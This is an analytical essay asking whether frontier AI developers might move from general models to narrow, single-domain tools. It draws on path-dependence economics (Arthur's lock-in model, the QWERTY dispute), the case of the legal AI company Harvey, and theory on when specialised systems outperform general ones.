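# Could frontier AI development shift from general models toward narrow tools?

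## What a shift from general models to narrow tools would mean

Most of the AI systems that became widely known in the 2020s, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, run on general models. A general model is a single model trained on broad data that people use for many unrelated tasks, from drafting letters to fixing software. Some writers call it a foundation model because other products are built on it. A narrow tool is an AI system whose abilities lie within one domain, such as playing chess or predicting the shapes of proteins. A general chatbot with branding and menus for legal work is still a general model, because its abilities extend beyond law.

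Narrow tools came first, and general models became central to the field only in the past several years. General models now make up the frontier, meaning the most capable models at a given time and the development effort behind them. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) likewise treats frontier AI as the part of general-purpose AI at or near the state of the art. In a shift toward narrow tools, leading developers would move some or all of their effort from general models to systems for single domains. A partial shift is easy to mistake for a complete one.

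### How developers make the two kinds of system

General models and narrow tools both usually start as a neural network, a mathematical structure with a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. To train it, the developer feeds the network an example, scores the output, adjusts the weights slightly to improve the score, and repeats this an enormous number of times. *Keep the Future Human*, by the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), distinguishes narrow from general systems by how they are scored. The score for a narrow system measures one task or a small family of tasks, and a new task requires retraining.

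The first score for a general model also sounds narrow, since it measures how well the model predicts the next piece of text, image or sound. Some people have called language models narrow for that reason. Aguirre answers that the training text records the results of countless different tasks, so a model has to learn something about those tasks to predict the text well. Transfer is the effect that training on one task has on performance at another. It can help or harm, and how much it helps largely determines whether a narrow tool can keep up with a general model in the tool's own domain.

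The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, sets out the stages of developing a general model. Developers first collect and clean the data. Pretraining, the broad prediction stage, then runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model. Aguirre estimated that training the models of early 2025 took 10^25 to 10^26 arithmetic operations. If every person on Earth did one calculation every five seconds, they would need around a billion years to do that many.

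After pretraining, developers fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data. A hospital supplier, for example, might fine-tune a general model on a large collection of radiological images. Developers also use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers and penalises bad ones. These later steps take less computing power than pretraining but more human labour. Finally, the developer combines the model with other software to make a system. ChatGPT, for instance, is a system that combines several models, including GPT-5, with a chat window, web access and filters. One company can build a system on a model that another company trained, as when a retailer's customer-service chatbot runs on another firm's general model.

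AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. A user can ask a chatbot about proteins, then about tax, then for a poem, but AlphaFold has no way to accept a tax question or a request for a poem. Aguirre describes this difference as one of predictability. A strong chess program makes moves that no human could foresee, but it only plays chess. GPT-4's developer trained it to generate text, and it acquired abilities that nobody at the company had planned.

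The difference between narrow and general systems is a matter of degree, as AlphaFold shows. Aguirre lists it as narrow, and so do Kerry and Mishra (2025) in *The myth of the monolith*, a Brookings Institution analysis. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, however, counts AlphaFold 3 as general-purpose because researchers can adapt models of this kind to other tasks, such as predicting how proteins interact or designing small ring-shaped proteins. All those tasks concern the structure of biological molecules, so AlphaFold is a narrow tool in the sense used here. Still, any count of narrow systems depends on how wide a domain the person counting allows.

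### Generality, autonomy and capability

People who favour narrow tools often also want systems that do not act on their own, or that stay below some level of skill. These are separate properties, and Aguirre draws them as three overlapping circles: autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope) and intelligence, or capability (competence at cognitive tasks). Aguirre places the greatest danger in the middle, where a system is high on all three.

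*Engineering the future*, a chapter of the same essay on the Keep The Future Human site, gives examples of systems in the outer parts of the diagram. A bot that bids in auctions is autonomous, but neither general nor very capable. A small language model is general, but neither capable nor autonomous. AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind system, is highly capable, but only at the board game Go.

Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, turned two of these properties into scales that run from 0 to 5. At 1 on the generality scale a system masters one task and cannot carry the skill even to a close neighbour. At 5 it can do the whole range of human cognitive work. On the autonomy scale, a system at 2 needs a person who stays engaged and ready to take over, and one at 4 can do everything by itself in certain circumstances. They scored four systems:

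| System | What it does | Autonomy | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | Plays Go | 3 | 1 |
| Waymo | Drives a car | 4 | 2 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | Answers in a chat window | 2 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | Chats and operates software | 3 | 3 |

The scores are two researchers' judgements of systems that are now old, but the pattern does not depend on the exact numbers. The most autonomous system in the table is a self-driving car, which does one job. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also classes self-driving cars as narrow, and excludes them from its scope for that reason. ChatGPT-3.5 was more general than the car but much less autonomous, because it only produced text in response to questions, and any action was up to the reader.

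Autonomy can also change while generality stays the same. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools scores one step higher than ChatGPT-3.5 on autonomy but the same on generality. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel stress that a system's profile changes when a developer adds tools, memory or access to outside services, even if the base model is the same. So a move to narrow tools would lower generality but would not determine the other two properties. Developers could build narrow tools that act on their own with superhuman skill. They could also keep a general model passive, but that would be a different kind of safety measure, since they would still be developing general models.

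### Three forms of the shift

The weakest form of this shift is growth in specialised products. Companies sell or adapt general models as tools for particular trades, such as law, radiology or accounting. A rising share of AI products that serve a single trade would be evidence of this growth, and that share is fairly easy to observe because companies advertise what they sell. However, the share doesn't show what kind of model the products use.

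In the middle form, coexistence, separately trained narrow systems take a large share of effort while general models keep improving. Identifying it requires measuring the share of training compute (the computing power that developers spend on training) and of research staff that goes to such systems, because a list of them is not enough. Kerry and Mishra see development moving in both directions at once. As evidence of the narrower direction, they cite AlphaFold and GraphCast, a Google DeepMind system for weather forecasting, and both would count toward coexistence. They also cite Meta's Llama 3 and Mistral's Mixtral, but these are open models that companies can tune for one domain, so they belong with specialised products. None of these examples shows what share of compute or staff goes to narrow systems.

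They also infer an opposite trend from survey data on business use, with generative tools rapidly absorbing functions that specialised systems once handled, such as fraud detection and medical imaging. Yet they also describe most medical-imaging systems as specialised models. Both statements could be true if general models are taking over from a small base, but determining which way the balance is moving requires figures for compute and staff, which are scarce. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the public knows little about how most advanced models are developed, particularly those that companies use only internally.

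In the strongest form of the shift, replacement, leading developers would stop advancing general models and build narrow tools instead. An end to the largest general training runs would be the sign of this, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that developers were still training larger models and had announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres.

This last sign could be misleading on its own. According to the same report, capability gains have come increasingly from further training after pretraining and from letting models compute for longer before they answer. A developer could therefore keep its pretraining runs the same size for a year and still make its general models much better. For narrow tools to replace general models, the later stages of general training would have to stop as well.

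### A legal assistant on a general base

Harvey, which sells AI to law firms, shows why these forms need separate signs. Its product is highly specialised, and the company is large. *Harvey Raises Another $550M At A $15.5B Valuation* (Ambrogi, 2026) reports a founder's claim that Harvey has more than $400 million in annual recurring revenue and more than 3,000 customers. Someone who counted products and revenue could take Harvey as strong evidence that narrow tools are winning.

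Harvey's product runs on a set of general models. In May 2025, the company added models from Anthropic and Google to the OpenAI models it already used (Harvey, 2025). It explained that general models had improved at basic legal reasoning, which made new ones much easier to adopt. Seven models now outperformed the Harvey system that the company had first tested on its own set of legal tasks less than a year earlier. Harvey's engineers could focus on task execution and on bringing in each firm's own knowledge. By March 2026, the product was sending each piece of work to whichever model suited it, with smaller and faster models for bulk jobs, according to *Why Harvey is Multi-Model by Design* (Grupen, 2026).

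In August 2026 Harvey announced Tenet, its first model, which it made by further training Kimi K3 for long legal tasks. Kimi K3 is a general model from the Chinese company Moonshot, which lets anyone download its weights. The Next Web's *Harvey's first in-house model for legal work is here* presented Tenet as a replacement for OpenAI's models inside Harvey's product. That sounds like a step toward a real narrow tool, but Tenet's broad abilities came from Moonshot's training, and Harvey added to them. 新智元's *叛变！OpenAI亲儿子竟然选了Kimi K3* (2026), a Chinese press account, put Harvey's training at about 150 chips over two months. If that is right, Harvey used less than a hundredth of the chips usually needed to pretrain a leading general model.

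So Harvey belongs to the first form, and its growth has worked against the third. For years it spent its customers' money on using general models, which helped fund the companies that train them. Tenet may change which developer benefits, but Harvey still depends just as much on somebody continuing to train general models. Many companies could work the way Harvey does while every frontier model remained general. If Harvey had trained a system from scratch on legal material, and that system could do little besides legal work, it would be a small piece of evidence for coexistence.

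### Who has a stake in the answer

Narrow tools appeal to people concerned with safety because the tools' scope is known in advance. Aguirre proposes building controllable tools instead of ever more general and autonomous systems. He wants governments to keep developers out of the middle of the three-circle diagram, and expects that companies facing limits on computing power would make smaller systems better and more specialised. How practical this proposal is depends on how hard it would be for developers to change course. A government might plausibly ask leading developers to switch to narrow tools if they could do so at moderate cost. Otherwise, it would be asking them to give up most of what they have built.

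Other people care about the shift because of cost. Harvey presented Tenet partly as a gain in cost-efficiency, and a company that buys every answer from an outside developer has little control over the price. Kerry and Mishra raise a third concern, that a research agenda centred on language models can crowd out investment in vision, robotics and scientific machine learning, and leave a country technically fragile if enthusiasm for language models cools. Coexistence would largely address the concerns about cost and research. It would do less to address Aguirre's, because the general models would keep improving.

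### Why a path can be hard to leave

Whether developers could change course depends partly on which approach works better and partly on what they and others have already done. Economists call an outcome path dependent when it depends on the order of earlier events as well as on present conditions. By this argument, if narrow systems had attracted the large investments first, the frontier might look different today even with the same underlying science.

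Path dependence can come from increasing returns to adoption, where a technology becomes more worthwhile to adopt as more people adopt it. It can also come from complementary investment, which is spending on hardware, skills or software whose value depends on a particular technology. A law firm makes such an investment when it trains its staff to work with a chatbot, as does a company that builds a data centre for very large models.

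Switching cost is the burden of leaving one technology for another, including retraining and coordination with others. It depends on which technology the user moves to. Harvey can move work from one general model to another with little disruption, because Grupen and colleagues designed the product for that. Before Harvey could move the same work to tools that do only law, somebody would have to build those tools.

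Lock-in means that small changes in costs or benefits no longer affect which technology people choose. It is stronger than path dependence, in which an industry may have adopted general models partly by accident of timing but still be ready to drop them once something slightly cheaper appears. A locked-in industry would keep them until switching offered a large advantage or enough of its members agreed to switch together.

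## Economic theory of how technologies become locked in

Economists can calculate how large an advantage a technology would need to dislodge a locked-in rival, if the market is simple enough. Most start from a model that W. Brian Arthur of Stanford University set out in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). In it, two new technologies compete to replace an old one, and each improves as more people use it. Textbook economics usually assumed diminishing returns instead, as with hydroelectric power, where the good dam sites run out. Arthur's assumption fits technologies such as supersonic aircraft, whose designers learned from the time that earlier models spent in the air.

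The idea met resistance. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) took six years and 14 rewrites to reach publication, according to IIASA, the Austrian research institute that issued the working paper version.

### Two technologies and a queue of adopters

Adopters choose between two technologies, A and B. They arrive one at a time, each with a worn-out machine to replace, so nobody can wait. Each picks whichever technology offers the higher return at that moment and keeps it for good. Half of the adopters, the R-agents, prefer A for their own reasons, and the other half, the S-agents, prefer B.

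An adopter's payoff is a base value plus a gain for every earlier adopter of the same technology. Let n_A and n_B be the numbers who have already chosen A and B. For an S-agent, A pays a_S + s·n_A and B pays b_S + s·n_B. Here b_S is larger than a_S, because S-agents prefer B, and s is the gain per earlier adoption. An S-agent will give up B and take A when

a_S + s·n_A > b_S + s·n_B,

which rearranges to

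n_A − n_B > (b_S − a_S)/s.

The left side is A's lead. The right side is a fixed barrier, which is high when S-agents strongly prefer B and low when they gain a lot from each adoption. R-agents face a matching barrier and switch to B once B's lead exceeds (a_R − b_R)/r, where r is their gain per adoption.

An observer of this market knows everything except the order in which the two types arrive. While A's lead lies between the barriers, it rises by one when an R-agent arrives and falls by one when an S-agent does. This is a random walk, like the running score in a series of coin tosses. Once the lead crosses the upper barrier, S-agents choose A as well, so every later adopter adds to the lead. Such barriers are called absorbing because the lead can never return across them. Arthur showed that when payoffs rise linearly with adoption, the walk is certain to reach one of the barriers eventually,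 so the two technologies cannot share the market indefinitely.

Douglas Puffert, an economic historian who surveyed this literature, gives a version with numbers. Each type of adopter gets 10 from its preferred technology and 8 from the other, and each adoption of a technology adds 0.1 to its payoff. The barrier is then (10 − 8)/0.1 = 20, and the market locks in once either technology leads by more than 20 adopters. This takes a little over 400 adopters on average. A split of 221 to 200 would be enough, even though the leader would have only 52.5% of the market.

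Chance has this much influence only because the two types are equally common. The online note *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* gives a formula for unequal numbers. If 55% of adopters prefer A and the other numbers stay the same, A wins about 98% of the time. A technology can therefore dominate through luck or through a modest preference that many people share, and its dominance alone doesn't show which. Arthur warned historians about this because they tend to look for reasons the winning technology was better.

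### What it costs to reverse the outcome

Arthur's paper also contains a formal meaning for reversibility. An outcome is "flexible" if an arbitrarily small change in one technology's payoff, starting at any stage, can alter how many people later choose A or B. Markets with diminishing returns are flexible, because the technology that gets ahead becomes less attractive and adopters keep returning to the point where a small payment sways them. Under increasing returns, a locked-in market is not flexible, and the payment needed to change someone's choice grows with every adoption. In the example, an adopter needs slightly more than the following to choose B:

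| A's lead | Payment to an S-agent | Payment to an R-agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 2 |
| 20 | none | 4 |
| 50 | 3 | 7 |
| 100 | 8 | 12 |
| 200 | 18 | 22 |

If A leads by 100 adopters, for instance, that lead is worth 10 to everyone who chooses A. An S-agent prefers B by 2, so it would take a payment of 8 to get one to choose B. An R-agent prefers A by 2, so it would take 12. Someone who wanted to move the whole market to B would have to pay about 120 adopters in a row, until B led by 20. The payments could then stop, because B would be locked in.

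This is why Arthur described subsidies in such markets as a razor's edge. A small subsidy to the excluded technology has no effect, while a large one drives out the dominant technology. No stable level of subsidy will therefore keep both in use, as a government might want for road and rail. If the government clearly prefers one technology, Arthur advises subsidising it at the outset, when a small payment can still affect the outcome.

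A market can fail the test of flexibility without being hard to change. If adoption added nothing to payoffs, R-agents would always choose A. A tiny subsidy for B would not change their choice, but a payment just over 2 always would. The size of the required payment, and whether it is still growing, matter more for judging in practice whether a market can be reversed.

A's advantage stops growing if returns level off. Suppose the gains end once a technology has 100 adopters, so that an S-agent's return from A can never exceed 18. If B has stalled at 50 adopters, an S-agent's return from B is 15, and the gap stays at 3 however many more people choose A. If B has reached 90 adopters, its return is 19 and S-agents choose it again. Arthur noted that two technologies can share a market in this situation. The existing lead of general models therefore matters less if wider use has stopped making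 them better or cheaper.

### David's conditions and the QWERTY dispute

Arthur's model shows how a lead can grow but does little to explain why real technologies behave this way. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) offers an explanation based on QWERTY, the standard typewriter keyboard.

Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, applied for a patent on a typewriter in 1867. Its typebars jammed when a typist struck keys in quick succession, so Sholes spent years rearranging the letters to reduce the jamming. The arms maker Remington took over manufacture in 1873 and finished the layout, now known as QWERTY. At the start of the 1880s the United States probably had not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines, and competitors were already selling designs without typebars. Some of these used the Ideal keyboard, whose home row held ten letters that can spell more than 70% of English words.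 Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of these rival machines began to offer QWERTY too.

David's explanation is touch typing, which arrived in the late 1880s and which its teachers adapted to Remington's keyboard from the beginning. It brought together three conditions:

- Technical interrelatedness: a keyboard was worth little to an office without a typist who had memorised it, and the typist's skill was worth little without the keyboard.
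- Economies of scale: the more offices bought QWERTY machines, the more it paid to learn QWERTY, and the more trained typists there were, the more it paid to buy the machines.
- Investment that is hard to undo: a typist could not cheaply relearn, whereas a manufacturer could cheaply fit a different keyboard, so the machines changed to suit the people.

Puffert explains that hard-to-undo investment creates a switching cost. Interrelated parts and increasing returns then make gradual change impractical, and sudden change is expensive because so many people have to coordinate. Railway track width persists for the same reasons, even though none of the original track or rolling stock is still in use.

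David went further and called QWERTY the wrong system. He cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s with a rival keyboard that August Dvorak had patented in 1932, according to which retraining typists paid for itself within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, reviewed the typing experiments and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. Puffert accepts that they showed that the most dramatic claims for Dvorak's keyboard rested on dubious experiments. The ergonomic studies they cited put the Dvorak keyboard's advantage at between two and six percent at most.

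However, they did not address David's account of how QWERTY won. They argued that sellers of other typewriters could have trained typists themselves but, as Puffert points out, gave no evidence that sellers did so in the years that mattered. Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability*, used probability theory and electronic search experiments to test several stories about the keyboard, and concluded that its history was path dependent, as David and Arthur had said. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, treat the layout as deliberate, creative design and stress the role of intellectual property, which earlier accounts had left out.

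There is thus much stronger evidence that early events helped QWERTY win than that QWERTY is a bad keyboard. Similarly, if the dominance of general models turned out to depend on which systems attracted money first, that would not show that narrow tools would have served users better.

### Three degrees of path dependence

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), Liebowitz and Margolis made that distinction into a general theory that sorts cases by whether anyone could have done better. They illustrated the categories with the contest between the home video formats VHS and Beta, which VHS won.

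If the formats were equally good and VHS won by chance, the outcome is first-degree path dependence. History decided the winner, but nobody lost by it. If Beta later turned out to be better, and nobody could have known this while people were choosing, the outcome is second-degree. People may regret it, but given what they knew they made no mistake. Third-degree path dependence requires an error that people could have avoided or could still correct. It would apply if buyers had preferred Beta from the start but failed to coordinate, or if switching to Beta today would bring benefits greater than all its costs and nobody arranged it. (Liebowitz and Margolis themselves thought VHS won because its tapes ran longer.)

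They regard only the third degree as a market failure and expect it to be very rare. Their argument uses another of Arthur's examples, in which all adopters are alike. Technology A gives the first adopter a payoff of 10, which rises by 0.1 with each adoption. Technology B gives the first adopter a payoff of only 4, but it rises by 0.3 with each adoption. Each new adopter picks A because its current payoff is higher, although B would have overtaken it after 30 adoptions.

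Liebowitz and Margolis reply that this can happen only if people are oddly ignorant. If everyone benefits from later adoptions and can see the whole table, they can all choose B from the start. If early adopters never share in the later gains, somebody has to compensate them for going first, and an owner of B has a reason to. The owner can sell B below cost at first and raise the price once it has improved. Liebowitz and Margolis compare this to a landowner who offers cheap leases to the first firms in a new district and collects higher rents when others follow.

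Arthur's table allows a rough check of this argument. Suppose nobody owns A, and B's owner pays each adopter just enough to choose B. The owner must pay the first 20 adopters a total of about 63. If 100 people adopt in all, the owner can recover up to about 950 from the later ones, so the investment is worthwhile.

If A already has 100 adopters when the owner begins, the cost rises to about 435. The owner would lose money if only 100 more adopters were to come, recovering about 320, but could recover about 3,200 if 200 were to come. An owner can therefore break a lock-in even late if the future market is large enough, which supports Liebowitz and Margolis's position in any fast-growing industry. But the calculation assumes that the owner knows how quickly B will improve, can raise the money, and can charge later users for the improvement.

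### Replies from David and Puffert

Puffert objects mainly to the first of those assumptions. Foresight is poor for new technologies in untested markets, and adopters and suppliers may all wrongly believe that A will keep yielding higher returns. Liebowitz and Margolis would call this second-degree path dependence and take it no further, but Puffert considers it important because the outcome depends on history and may be worse than an available alternative. History can also matter when firms look ahead. Rival firms plan and spend to make their own technology the standard, but their information and control are imperfect, so early events can still determine which firm gets the profits.

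David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, objected to the categories themselves. If everyone would gain from a switch even after paying all the costs of arranging it, rational people would already have switched. Third-degree path dependence could therefore hardly last, and its rarity proves little. David and Arthur use "lock-in" to mean a stable state that a system leaves only when an outside shock changes its conditions. Such a state may be good, bad or no worse than the alternatives.

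David also pointed out that the expense of switching technologies counts as a cost. If switching is now too expensive to be worthwhile, keeping the current technology may be efficient today, but an earlier choice could have avoided the expense. A government can solve some problems that private bargaining cannot, though its remedy may cost more than it is worth.

The economic historian Deirdre McCloskey had asked why a company with 3,000 typists had not found it profitable to install a better keyboard. In *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, David (1999) called this test circular, because it assumes that markets correct their failures and then treats the absence of a correction as proof that nothing failed. The most profitable choice for one firm, given everyone else's past choices, may not be the best one for all firms together. David also asked why only one side had to produce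 measurements, when the sceptics had not shown that the losses were small.

Liebowitz and Margolis were right that anyone who claims an industry is stuck with the wrong technology should explain why nobody has made money by fixing it. Such explanations do exist, and the best ones involve benefits that no owner can charge for, or costs that fall on people other than the buyer and seller.

David advised governments to keep options open for longer than impatient buyers and sellers would like, and to use that time to learn about the alternatives. He did not conclude that governments should pick winners. His advice is most useful before a technology is locked in, since afterward the problem is how to get out.

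### Six routes out of lock-in

Cowan and Kline (1996), in *The Implications of Potential “Lock-In” in Markets for Renewable Energy*, describe several obstacles to leaving an established technology. People may benefit only if they all switch together. The alternative is usually underdeveloped, so the first users get poor results while it improves. Later users benefit from those improvements, but there is no market through which they can pay the first users for them. For example, a hospital that adopted an immature narrow tool would put up with its early problems and receive no compensation from hospitals that later bought a much better version.

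Locked-in technologies sometimes lose their position. In *Escaping Lock-in*, a study of the electric car, Cowan and Hulten (1996) identified six ways this can happen, and Cowan and Kline applied them to energy. The last column here extends them to general models.

| Route | How it works | Possible form in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis in the existing technology | It stops doing its job, or its costs rise | General models stop improving, become much more expensive to run, or cause a serious accident |
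| Regulation | A rule makes everyone move together or forces a new product onto the market | Governments limit the training of general models |
| Technological breakthrough | The alternative becomes much cheaper or better | A new method trains excellent narrow tools with little data |
| Niche market | Some users support the alternative while it improves | A health service buys separately trained medical systems |
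| Change in taste | Buyers start to want different features | Customers come to value predictability more than breadth |
| New scientific results | Research changes estimates of a technology's side effects | Researchers establish more clearly what harm general models do |

Regulation works best when the only problem is coordination. When Sweden moved its traffic from the left side of the road to the right on a single day, every driver was better off moving as long as the others did too. A shift to narrow tools would be harder to bring about through regulation, because some developers might be worse off even if they all switched on the same day, and those developers would have a reason to go back.

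Cowan and Kline say that a niche helps only if its users press producers for improvements and the producers look for new customers outside it. A narrow tool can thrive in one field for years without its producers looking for customers elsewhere. AlphaFold's success with proteins, for example, gives a law firm no reason to stop using a chatbot.

Breakthroughs are hard to plan, though governments can make them more likely by funding research. Expecting a breakthrough can also help a technology enter a market. Cowan and Kline remark that nuclear power entered electricity generation because of a breakthrough that people only imagined. Several routes can also combine, as when new evidence of harm leads to regulation and the regulation creates a niche. Cowan and Hulten thought this was the most likely way for electric cars to gain a foothold, and were otherwise pessimistic about a quick change.

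### Which assumptions fit AI

Arthur deliberately left ownership out of the model. Its technologies are open to everyone and nobody can set their price, and a footnote in the 1983 paper excludes patented techniques and trade secrets. AI companies own their models and set prices for them, and most keep the leading ones secret. They could therefore use the kind of strategy that Liebowitz and Margolis describe. A company that expected narrow tools to win could sell them below cost until they improved. But the owner of a general model could cut its prices too, and would have revenue from many other uses to pay for the cuts. Some companies also make both kinds of system. Google DeepMind makes AlphaFold as well as general models, so it could move staff and chips from one to the other without having to persuade buyers.

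Developers also look ahead, unlike Arthur's adopters. Liebowitz and Margolis expect foresight to prevent mistakes, but Arthur found in the 1989 article that rational expectations about what others will choose can make lock-in worse. David made a similar point about keyboards, arguing that a system may win merely because buyers expect it to. If investors believe that next year's general model will match any narrow tool, they may not fund a narrow tool that would be better today, which helps make their belief true. Laboratory experiments can test whether people who can see the payoffs coordinate on the better technology or follow the crowd.

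Adopters in the economic model keep the version they first bought forever, whereas AI customers usually rent access to a model and get improvements as the developer makes them. Customers such as Harvey, which can switch between general models with little disruption, are much freer to change than a typist who learned QWERTY. David's third condition applies better to developers, who have put money into data centres and spent years learning how to train general models. How strongly this locks them in depends on how much of that investment would keep its value if they built narrow tools instead.

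General models and narrow tools are only partly rivals. Harvey built its legal model, Tenet, cheaply on a general one, and this kind of help weakens lock-in. In the example with a barrier of 20, suppose that each adoption of one technology also adds 0.05 to the payoff of the other, half of what it adds to its own. The barrier then rises to 40. This is a reason to expect specialised products to survive alongside general models, but not a reason to expect them to replace those models.

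Systems trained from scratch get less of this help, and they compete with general models for chips and researchers. *An Essay on The Existence and Causes of Path Dependence* (Page, 2005) shows that increasing returns are neither necessary nor sufficient for path dependence, and that a limited budget can produce it because one choice excludes another. Early spending on general models could therefore have shaped the field even if wider use had not improved them.

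The model's largest gap on safety is that only adopters receive payoffs. The harm that worries Aguirre would fall largely on people who never chose the technology. A company that built safer narrow tools could charge its customers for better service but could not charge the rest of the world for a lower risk of disaster, so the ownership argument fails for that part of the benefit.

Energy is the closest precedent. Unruh (2000), in *Understanding carbon lock-in*, argues that fossil-fuel technologies and the institutions that govern them became locked in together, and that this slows the spread of carbon-saving alternatives despite their apparent environmental and economic advantages. Cowan and Kline note that nobody pays for the damage that greenhouse gases do, and mention the usual remedy, a tax on the pollutant.

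With Arthur's numbers, the effect of such a tax depends heavily on its timing. Suppose each adoption of A does harm worth 5 to outsiders. Adopters ignore it, so the barrier stays at 20. A government then taxes A at 5, the full value of the harm. If A's lead is below 30, both types of adopter now choose B, and the market moves to B permanently. If the lead is between 30 and 70, each type follows its own preference and either technology can still win. Above 70, everyone keeps choosing A despite the tax. To bring about a switch at that point, the government would have to set the tax well above the measured harm, pay adopters to move, or order them to.

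## Theory of when specialised systems beat general ones

Arthur's model takes each technology's base value as given. For a narrow tool, that value comes from how much better or cheaper a system can be in one domain when its developer ignores all the others. If that advantage is large and lasts for years, narrow tools could spread with little help. If a new general model erases it every few months, a government that wanted narrow tools would have to keep paying for them.

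In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun, argue that specialised systems have a lasting advantage because no learning method can be best at everything, tasks can interfere with one another inside a single model, and every developer's resources are finite. They expect a system that has to both predict how proteins fold and fold laundry to do each job worse than a system specialised for it. AlphaFold is their main example of what a developer can achieve by concentrating on one problem.

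### The No Free Lunch theorem

The argument relies on the No Free Lunch theorem, which Wolpert and Macready published in 1997. A version of it applies to learning from examples. In a small case, four objects each have a label of 0 or 1, and a program sees three of the labels and has to guess the fourth. There are 16 ways to label the objects, and whatever the program has seen, two of them remain possible, one with a last label of 0 and one with a last label of 1. Averaged over all 16, every method of guessing is right exactly half the time, so a method that does well on some labellings does equally badly on others.

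This average gives every labelling the same weight, and when there are many objects, almost all labellings have no pattern. Real tasks have patterns. For example, proteins with similar sequences tend to fold in similar ways, and the same grammar helps a model process both contracts and medical records. A learner that assumes such regularities will do better on real tasks and worse only on patternless ones, which nobody needs to solve.

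The theorem also gives no reason to limit a system to a single domain. A learner has to suit some class of problems, but that class could be protein folding or everything that people write about. Goldfeder and colleagues use the theorem mainly, and effectively, against definitions of artificial general intelligence that cover every computable task. They accept that newer "general" methods succeed by exploiting strong structure in a family of tasks. So the theorem rules out a machine that is best at everything, but it does not show that a medical model gets worse at medicine when its developer also trains it on law.

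In December 2025, Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, objected to LeCun's version of the argument. According to Goldfeder and colleagues, he said LeCun had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis considers the human brain extremely general, because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people never have enough of these, and so can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. For example, Magnus Carlsen is widely regarded as the best human chess player in history, yet programs that beat him are not hard to write.

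Both Hassabis and his critics may be right, because he was describing what a brain could do without limits and they were describing what it can do with them. Neither claim determines whether narrow tools would outperform general models, since a tiny fraction of all possible problems could still include every task that anyone would pay a machine to do.

### Finite resources and transfer between tasks

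The point about finite resources applies to real developers. *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence* (Leitão Filho, Barros Filho and colleagues, 2026) applies it to models of equal capacity, proposing that a model focused on a few domains outperforms a general one in those domains, and that the gap grows with the number of domains the general model has to cover. The researchers built a small example, Mini-Enedina, which has 37.5 million parameters (weights) and does only one kind of calculation, on how beams bend.

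The proposition assumes that training in one domain does little for the others. To see how much this assumption matters, suppose a general developer divides its training equally among 100 domains, and each unit of training in one domain is worth some fraction of a unit in every other. Each domain then benefits from its own 1% of the budget plus that fraction of the other 99%.

| Value of a unit of training in another domain | Effective training per domain, as a share of the general developer's budget |
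|---|---|
| −0.005 | 0.5% |
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.05 | 6% |
| 0.2 | 20.8% |

A specialist with the same total budget would put 100% into its one domain and be far ahead in every row. But if its market is a hundredth of the size, it may be able to spend only a hundredth as much, which gives it 1%. It would then tie with the general model when there is no transfer and lose whenever transfer is positive. Comparisons at equal capacity leave out this difference in budgets, which favours any company that can sell one model to many industries. (Diminishing returns to training would narrow the gap, because the twentieth unit of training adds less than the first.)

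The first row of the table shows negative transfer, in which training on other tasks hurts performance. Goldfeder and colleagues give two causes. Tasks may compete for capacity in the same weights, or they may require opposite changes to the same weight, so that progress on one undoes progress on the other.

Developers can reduce this interference without giving up generality. Some models contain many groups of weights and send each input to only a few of them. Goldfeder and colleagues see this design as a concession that specialisation works. However, all of the specialisation is inside one general model, which the developer trains as a whole. The more developers can gain from this kind of specialisation, the less reason they have to build separate narrow tools.

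### Scarce and plentiful capacity

In *Optimal Multitask Representations Under a Rate Constraint*, Stiles and Wornell (2026) model a system that can keep only a limited number of bits of information about each input. They show mathematically that the better choice between a specialist and a generalist can depend on that limit. If the input has 16 independent features, for example, a specialist keeps information about four of them, while a generalist keeps some about all 16.

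With 16 bits in total, the specialist uses four bits for each of its four features, which leaves 1/256 of the uncertainty about them (measured as variance). The generalist uses one bit for each of the 16 features, which leaves a quarter of the uncertainty. With 64 bits, the generalist can use four bits per feature and reduce the uncertainty about all of them to 1/256. The specialist then encodes its four features even more precisely but still has no information about the other 12.

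Stiles and Wornell prove that when systems have a limited budget of information about each input, the specialist does better at small budgets and the generalist at large ones. This holds if the specialist's features matter more than average for the tasks in question and the features it ignores matter at least a little. If the ignored features don't matter at all, the generalist no longer has this reason to overtake. This is the case in chess, since a chess program needs to know nothing about the rest of the world, but not in law, where a case can depend on medicine, accounting or engineering. Because the budget is measured in information, the result does not imply any particular number of weights or amount of computing power at which general models overtake.

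In *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, Dalla Riva (2026) proved a theorem about the case where capacity is plentiful. The paper defines a model's excess loss as the extra error it makes in predicting text because it treats different situations as the same. For example, a model that cannot tell two drugs apart has excess loss on any text where the difference matters. The theorem states that a generalist with zero excess loss on a mixture of tasks also has zero excess loss on each task in the mixture, so it matches every specialist on the specialist's own task.

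A generalist with zero excess loss on the mixture also has zero excess loss on each separate task, because the mixture's excess loss is an average of the tasks' excess losses, none of which can be negative. A specialist does worse than this generalist on any other task that depends on a distinction the specialist has not kept.

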